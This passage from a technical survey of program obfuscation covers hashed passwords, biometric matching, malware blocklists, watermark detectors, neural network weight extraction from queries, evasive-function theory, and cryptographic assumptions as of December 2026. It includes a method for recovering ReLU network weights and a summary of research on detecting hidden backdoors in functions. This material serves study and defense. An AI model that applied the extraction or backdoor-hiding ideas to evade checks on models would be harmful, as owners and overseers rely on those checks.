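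That estimate comes from about 100,000 computer-generated people whose two photographs have similar expressions. It is based on the spread of distances between different people's substrings, which can miss a few values that are much more likely than the rest. Everyone's bits also go through the same unsalted hash, so an attacker can test each guess against all 100,000 people at once, which saves up to 17 bits of work. At ten billion hashes a second, finding any one person's substring would then take about nine months, compared with about 74,000 years for a specific person's.

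When people's expressions varied, the public networks separated people less well, so the system had to use shorter substrings with much less entropy. For that case, Bienstock and colleagues propose replacing the hash with a keyed function whose key stays in secure hardware. A thief with only the database could then no longer test guesses, as in the encrypted-input model.

### Blocklists, watermarks and released messages

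Antivirus software often compares files with a blocklist. It computes a similarity hash, which changes only slightly when a file changes slightly, and raises an alarm if the hash is close to a listed value. An obfuscated blocklist could contain one compute-and-compare program per entry and run on every customer's computer.

This would hide an entry from people who have never seen a similar file. But an attacker who wrote a malicious program has a copy of it, and could keep changing that copy until it no longer matched the obfuscated list. The attacker could do this offline, without alerting the antivirus company.

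*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) keeps the list on a server and uses an interactive protocol. The sender of a file first runs a resource-intensive check, which hides the file from the server and the list from the sender. A garbled circuit computes the similarity hash, so a dishonest sender cannot submit the hash of a different file. A private matching protocol then compares the hash with the list.

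If the file passes, the server stores a token for it. Each recipient can check with little overhead that the token is still valid before opening the file, even if the server has updated the blocklist since the first check. For a 194-kilobyte attachment, computing the similarity hash in one large garbled circuit would take 231 times as long as the method of Zhang and colleagues and use 43,505 times as much network traffic. Neither version is an obfuscated program, because nobody can run the check without the server. This requirement lets the server limit how many variants a malware author tests.

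A watermark detector could use a network to extract a string of bits from a picture, correct errors, and compare the result with a hidden mark. The compute-and-compare theorem applies only if the mark is unpredictable given the network and any public pictures. Companies usually publish the pictures they watermark. Each one is an input the detector accepts, and anyone who also knew the extraction network could compute the mark from it, so the theorem would not apply. It could apply to a watermark used only on pictures that never leave a company's archive.

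The message-releasing version can protect part of a model that only some customers have paid for. The owner encrypts that part's weights and puts the decryption key in a digital locker that opens with a long random licence code. This needs only a hash and works for a part of any size, but each paying customer gets the weights in readable form.

### Recovering weights from answers

When a network gives useful answers to ordinary queries, the answers themselves can reveal its weights, as they do for linear classifiers.

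For networks with ReLU neurons, the attacker looks for points where a neuron switches on. Suppose one neuron computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 and replaces negative values with zero, and the network multiplies the result by 4. The output is constant where the sum is negative, and rises by 12 for each unit of x₁ and by 8 for each unit of x₂ where the sum is positive. The change in slope gives the ratio 3 : 2, and the switching point (2, 0) gives the constant −6. With many neurons, the attacker groups the switching points by neuron, works out on which side each neuron is active, and computes the first layer's outputs, then uses these as known inputs to attack the next layer.

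In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke TraintoDefend, which they describe as the only defence that was still believed to work. It trains pairs of neurons to have similar weights, in the hope that they will switch on together and blur the attacker's measurements. Earlier attacks had failed to extract protected networks within 48 hours.

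Wu and colleagues found that similar neurons can switch at different points. The old attack had failed because it grouped switching points by comparing only some of the weights, so it confused similar neurons. Comparing all the available weights and the constant raised recovery of the first layer from 0 to 100 per cent on six small networks trained on handwritten digits. The largest relative error was about two parts in ten million.

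In these experiments, the attacker could submit any real numbers and see the network's exact numerical outputs. Rounding the outputs is not a reliable defence, because an attacker can measure slopes over longer distances. Returning only the label is not reliable either, as Ito and colleagues showed with their label-only attack. These methods have exactly recovered only fairly small networks, and they do not show that anyone can reconstruct a large language model this way.

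### Networks that cannot be learned or obfuscated

Some shallow networks resist every efficient extraction method, at least when their inputs are bits. Under standard assumptions, the functions that Barak and colleagues proved impossible to obfuscate fit into threshold circuits of constant depth. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum s reaches a threshold t. For whole numbers, two ReLU neurons can compute the same thing:

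max(0, s − t + 1) − max(0, s − t).

This difference is 1 when s is at least t and 0 otherwise. Networks with a fixed number of layers can therefore compute the unobfuscatable functions too. No efficient algorithm can learn all of these functions from queries, because if one could, the functions would have trivial VBB obfuscators. The theorem concerns specially constructed networks and does not show whether a particular trained network can be obfuscated.

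*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares learning and hiding through a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f and then receives a random input x*. The attacker makes a second function from the same class that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the full code of either f, with another random input, or the altered function, with x*, and must decide which function it received.

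If the class is efficiently learnable, the defender can win efficiently. He runs the program on random inputs and learns a function from its answers, which will almost never include an altered one. He then checks whether this function agrees with the program on the input he received.

For general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues use iO to show that no efficient defender can always win. The obfuscation hides where the altered circuit differs from the original. A defender with unlimited computing power could still win if the alterations were rare enough, so the attacker's advantage comes from computational hardness.

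Decision trees show that a class can be hard to learn but still poor at hiding changes to its functions. When inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender can win by evaluating the tree once. A path with k tests applies to a fraction 2^−k of all inputs, so a change that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of an unusually long path, whose length the defender can see. This defense requires the program to be given as a tree, but an obfuscator usually outputs a general circuit, which has no visible paths to measure.

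Neurons can simulate the gates of any circuit, so the negative result also holds for the class of all polynomial-size networks with any number of layers. It does not follow for networks with only a few layers, because the circuits used in the proof may be deep.

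## What the constructions share and where they differ

This table compares the main constructions. "Plain" means that the proof uses neither a perfect hash function nor a black-box group.

| Test and method | Condition on the secret | Assumption | Proof model | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, salted hash | none | ideal hash | random oracle | worst-case VBB | 128 bytes, 0.0002 s |
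| Password, pair (r, r^x) | none | DDH with one high-entropy exponent | plain | worst-case VBB, relaxed error bound | under 1 MB, 0.014 s |
| Password, iterated permutation | none | a permutation that small circuits can hardly ever invert | plain | the same | 220 MB, 12 s |
| Password, deterministic encryption | best guess below 2^(−n^δ) | LWE | plain | average-case VBB | 3 GB, 2.5 s for a related lattice scheme |
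| Hyperplane | none, in a fixed dimension | no attack on the exponents beats linear tests | plain | worst-case VBB, relaxed error bound | one group element per coordinate |
| Wildcards, group | uniform pattern, more than order log n fixed bits | none beyond the model | generic group | average-case VBB | 2 KB for 64 bits |
| Wildcards, ring lattice | fixed bits unpredictable given the wildcard positions | entropic Ring-LWE | plain | average-case VBB | 748 GB for 64 bits |
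| Wildcards, binary code | uniform pattern, a constant share of wildcards | LPN | plain | average-case VBB | 295 KB for 1,024 bits |
| Hamming distance, code and hash | min-entropy a constant fraction of n | none | plain | hides any fact chosen in advance | a short sketch and a hash |
| Hamming distance, small primes | high Hamming-ball min-entropy | modular subset product | plain | average-case VBB | 1 KB, 14 ms for 511 bits |
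| Decision tree | accepted box hard to hit | ideal hash | random oracle | VBB for one accepting path | 1 MB for two 64-bit features, 16 GB for four |
| Compute-and-compare | target has λ^ε bits of pseudo-entropy given f | LWE | plain | average-case VBB | about 10^79 bytes for a small network, by estimate |

Almost all of these programs turn the input into one value and check it against a stored hash, the identity element of a group, or zero. A wrong input gives a value that looks random. The classes differ mainly in how much a program can compute before that check.

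The constructions in three rows rely on LWE or LPN, which cryptographers have studied for years. But compute-and-compare obfuscation needs an unusually large modulus, the LPN scheme needs very long patterns, and deterministic encryption needs high-entropy passwords. Dodis and Smith's code-and-hash scheme needs no hardness assumption.

The password pair and the hyperplane test rely on special variants of DDH, although ordinary DDH is enough for a uniformly random password. Fewer people have tried to break entropic Ring-LWE, the modular subset product problem or the permutation assumption than have tried to break DDH. The proofs that assume an ideal hash or a generic group cover only attackers who treat the hash or group as a black box.

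Constructions proved secure without an idealised model usually produce larger programs, as the two rows for 64-bit patterns show. An engineer who needs a small program for anything beyond checking a random password will probably have to rely on an idealised model or on the assumed hardness of a little-studied problem.

### How far evasiveness goes

If the secrets are random enough, every class in the table is evasive, except on trivial inputs such as the zero vector for hyperplanes. In 2014, Barak and colleagues asked what follows from evasiveness alone.

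Virtual grey-box (VGB) security relaxes VBB by giving the simulator unlimited computation time, though it can still make only polynomially many queries. This makes VGB much weaker than VBB for many programs. For example, a few answers from a pseudorandom function usually determine its secret key, but extracting the key takes an infeasible amount of computation. A simulator with unlimited time can extract it, so an obfuscator that prints the key in plain text satisfies VGB but violates VBB.

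Barak and colleagues prove that average-case VBB and average-case VGB coincide for every evasive class. Queries to a random evasive program all return 0, so no amount of computing time can extract information from the answers.

Obfuscating evasive programs is also the hard part of obfuscating programs in general. For any class of programs that fit into m bits, a learner with unlimited time can list all the programs that agree with the answers so far, and query any input on which at least a fraction ε of them disagree with the majority. Each answer removes at least that fraction of the list, so the learner stops after about 0.7 · m/ε queries, or 700,000 for m = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000. On any input, nearly all the remaining programs then agree with the majority, so the difference between the real program and the majority is almost evasive. An obfuscator could publish the majority program, which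 queries reveal anyway, and hide only the difference.

Barak and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. If every evasive class had an average-case VGB obfuscator, every class of circuits would have a slightly weaker one. The weaker obfuscator's simulator needs slightly more than polynomially many queries, and the obfuscator may be inefficient unless iO exists. An owner who publishes the discoverable rules of a decision tree and hides its one narrow box makes the same split by hand.

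However, some evasive classes have no obfuscator. Barak and colleagues prove this for Turing machines, which are programs that take inputs of any length. A variant of the 2001 counterexample shows how. Each program in the class has two random secrets, α and β. Given α and a position, it returns the bit of β at that position. It also accepts any program that returns all of β when run on α. Any fixed input has only a negligible probability of being accepted, so the class is evasive. But the obfuscated program itself returns β when run on α, so it accepts its own code. Anyone who has the program therefore has an accepting input, which breaks input-hiding. If half of the programs in the class always reject instead, an attacker can use the same test to tell which kind they hold, which violates average-case VBB and VGB.

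A circuit's obfuscated code may be too long to fit within its fixed input length. Barak and colleagues still construct a class of evasive circuits with no worst-case VBB obfuscator. Wichs and Zirdelis describe the 2014 results as also ruling out average-case VBB for all evasive functions if attackers have auxiliary input, but the theorem for circuits covers only the worst case, and the average-case theorem concerns Turing machines.

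### Finding an accepted input

An average-case VBB obfuscator can reveal an accepted input. Suppose an obfuscator hides a random plane in three dimensions exactly as Canetti and colleagues do, but also prints a random point on the plane. About p of the p² possible planes contain that point. Any yes/no fact fixed in advance holds for almost the same share of those planes as of all planes, with a typical difference of about 2^−128 for a 256-bit prime p. The point therefore reveals no such fact, and by the hyperplane assumption neither does the rest of the code. Yet anyone can read the printed point, which is an input the program accepts. The example by Barak and colleagues also relies on an assumption about hyperplanes.

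VBB does imply input-hiding when an accepted input reveals more about the secret. With wildcard patterns and Hamming balls, anyone who has an accepted input, including a legitimate user, can find the secret bits by flipping the input's bits. Under VBB, nobody can learn those bits from the code, so nobody can find an accepted input from it either. This argument doesn't apply to hyperplanes, because a point on the plane doesn't reveal the secret in this way.

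A compute-and-compare program may accept a vast number of inputs, but f maps all of them to the same y. The theorem holds even if the attacker knows f, provided y stays unpredictable. Suppose the attacker finds an accepted x with probability p. He then computes y = f(x) and the parity of randomly selected bits of y. If his search fails, he guesses the parity by tossing a coin. He is therefore right with probability 1/2 + p/2. Under VBB security, his advantage over a coin toss must be negligible, so p must be negligible too. Wichs and Zirdelis can therefore claim that their obfuscator also prevents attackers from finding accepted inputs.

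Barak and colleagues combine their two constructions for polynomial tests into one obfuscator with both guarantees, but it needs a kind of multilinear map that attackers have since broken.

### Several programs from related secrets

The guarantees in the table are for a single program. A second program built from the same secret, or from a related one, is dependent auxiliary input, and its effect varies widely between constructions. Several of the effects below follow directly from how the constructions work, not from a published theorem.

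Salted hashes cope best. In the random oracle model, two obfuscations of one password with different salts look like unrelated random strings.

The pair (r, r^x) also remains secure when passwords are related in simple ways. Anyone can turn it into a pair for ax + b, for any known a and b, so publishing obfuscations of both x and ax + b gives an attacker no new information. Passwords related by a square, such as x and x², need a stronger assumption. Bitansky and Canetti's theorem about many related passwords uses a simulator with unlimited computing time, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee for sufficiently random passwords, because VBB and VGB are then equivalent. For hyperplanes, anyone can make a fresh copy of the same program by raising all its values to a random power, but there is no proof from the original assumption that programs for different hyperplanes are secure when published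 together.

The LPN scheme for wildcards reveals the whole pattern if its owner obfuscates that pattern twice with different random tables. With 1,024 positions, the hidden choice of columns amounts to 2,048 unknown bits. One program gives only 1,152 linear equations in those bits, but two give 2,304, enough for Gaussian elimination to find the pattern in moments. Using the same table twice prevents this, but it makes the two programs identical, so anyone can see that they test the same pattern.

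Approximate matchers lose security more slowly, because each new program leaks only a little more about the secret. With the small-primes scheme, however, an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms gets a full equation between large numbers from each program, and may need far fewer programs to recover the secret.

If two versions of a decision tree use the same hash functions, the padding no longer hides the real entries they share. Any entry that appears in both lists must come from a real box, because the random padding differs. Using fresh hash functions for each version would avoid this.

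The theorem for compute-and-compare programs covers two programs with independent targets, even if they share f, but a shared target y is a problem. If one program is a plain password check for y, anyone who holds it can tell y from any other value, so y has no pseudo-entropy left. Computing y is still infeasible, so the version of the theorem for unpredictable targets can cover the second program. That version needs an extra ingredient, which Wichs and Zirdelis obtain either from a random oracle or from the exponential hardness of DDH on elliptic curves.

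### The assumptions in December 2026

The second of those options no longer holds. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that solving logical formulas of a standard type, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Researchers in Bochum used the result to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. As kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports, their classical algorithm takes time

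2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4)))

for curves over a b-bit prime field. This grows more slowly than any exponential in b, so DDH on these curves isn't exponentially hard.

This has had no practical effect so far. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a 256-bit curve would be about 152, while the standard attack takes about 2^128 steps. 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, finds that a single step of a later, deterministic algorithm would take far more work than the standard attack on such a curve. The method behind the disproof of ETH is even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

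The disproof does not rule out obfuscators that protect every password. Wee showed that these can exist only if circuit satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of input bits. The new algorithm is too slow on the circuits in Wee's argument to contradict this condition, because rewriting a circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate, and these circuits have far more gates than free input bits.

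A separate discovery may have more immediate consequences. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to move faster to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Its press release refers to undisclosed findings by AI companies that affect some systems now in use (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Valsorda (2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger curves. British officials see "no immediate threat" (also quoted in Tsai 2026).

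If Valsorda is right, an ordinary computer could recover the secrets in password pairs, hyperplane tests and group-based wildcard tables on such curves. Larger groups might help for a while, but a large quantum computer would break those too. An owner can't recall an obfuscated program once people have copied it, so a secret that must stay hidden for twenty years needs an assumption that will hold that long.

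Lattice assumptions have split into two groups. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, it covers some versions of Ring-LWE and of a related problem, Module-LWE. Its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

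where n is the degree of the polynomials, a power of two, and k is the number of polynomial components in the lattice. For fixed k, this is only slightly more than polynomial. The constants are enormous, and CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard encryption keys. On lattices without the extra structure, Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical.

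Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, while plain LWE apparently still does. That would not affect the compute-and-compare theorem but would put the entropic Ring-LWE theorem for wildcards in doubt. CIRG does not mention the entropic version, and nobody seems to have publicly settled whether the algorithm covers it. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the modulus, error size and rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

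But the entropic version can't be safer than ordinary Ring-LWE with the same parameters. An attacker who sees a·s + e, where s is one of the specially structured secrets, can pick a uniformly random t and add a·t. The result, a·(s + t) + e, is an ordinary Ring-LWE instance with a uniformly random secret. If the attacker can solve it, subtracting t gives s. So the only open question is whether Anthropic's algorithm works for the ring, modulus and errors that the obfuscator uses. Cousins and colleagues' 64-bit program uses polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, a power of two, so its ring may well be of the affected type.

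Owners who worry about this can obfuscate the same patterns under plain LWE, but only in theory, because the programs would be far larger. Rings are the usual way to shrink lattice schemes, so the attack also makes it harder to make the general construction small enough to use.

Plain LWE also came into question this year. In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft that claims a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, to which earlier work had connected LWE. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that several of the main proofs were only sketches and that a contrary result had not been withdrawn after revisions in October. If the algorithm works, compute-and-compare programs would probably be among the first constructions to become insecure, because their modulus is so large compared with the noise that an attacker can add more noise and still have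 a solvable problem.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction, uses the ETH result to attack Ring-LWE with binary secrets on classical computers, and extends the method to plain LWE. The attack is slightly faster than exponential when the errors are small enough, but only at astronomical sizes. It does not contradict the compute-and-compare theorem, which assumes only that LWE has no polynomial-time attack. LPN has had a slightly subexponential algorithm since 2000, and constructions that use LPN never relied on its being harder than that algorithm allows.

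The two AI-aided proofs that made news in July don't change any of these assumptions. They concern unclonable encryption, as zkSecurity notes in its newsletter. Such schemes encrypt messages into quantum states that nobody can copy.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation would add

iO would replace the whole collection of special-purpose obfuscators with one. Because it hides as much as any obfuscator of comparable size, it would inherit the average-case guarantees in the table wherever their assumptions hold, provided the owner pads the program suitably first. It would not automatically extend them. In 2014, Barak and colleagues knew of no evasive class for which iO gave VBB or input-hiding unless another obfuscator already did. iO also can't protect a classifier whose answers reveal its weights. The 2020 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on elliptic curves with pairings,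 so a large quantum computer would break it, although the slightly subexponential attacks of 2026 are too slow to contradict its assumptions. Its cost is still prohibitive. It obtains iO by nesting encryption schemes, roughly one layer per input bit, and the proof goes through the possible inputs one by one, which forces the keys to grow with the input length. Even the simpler candidates based on multilinear maps were impractical for a 16-bit password.
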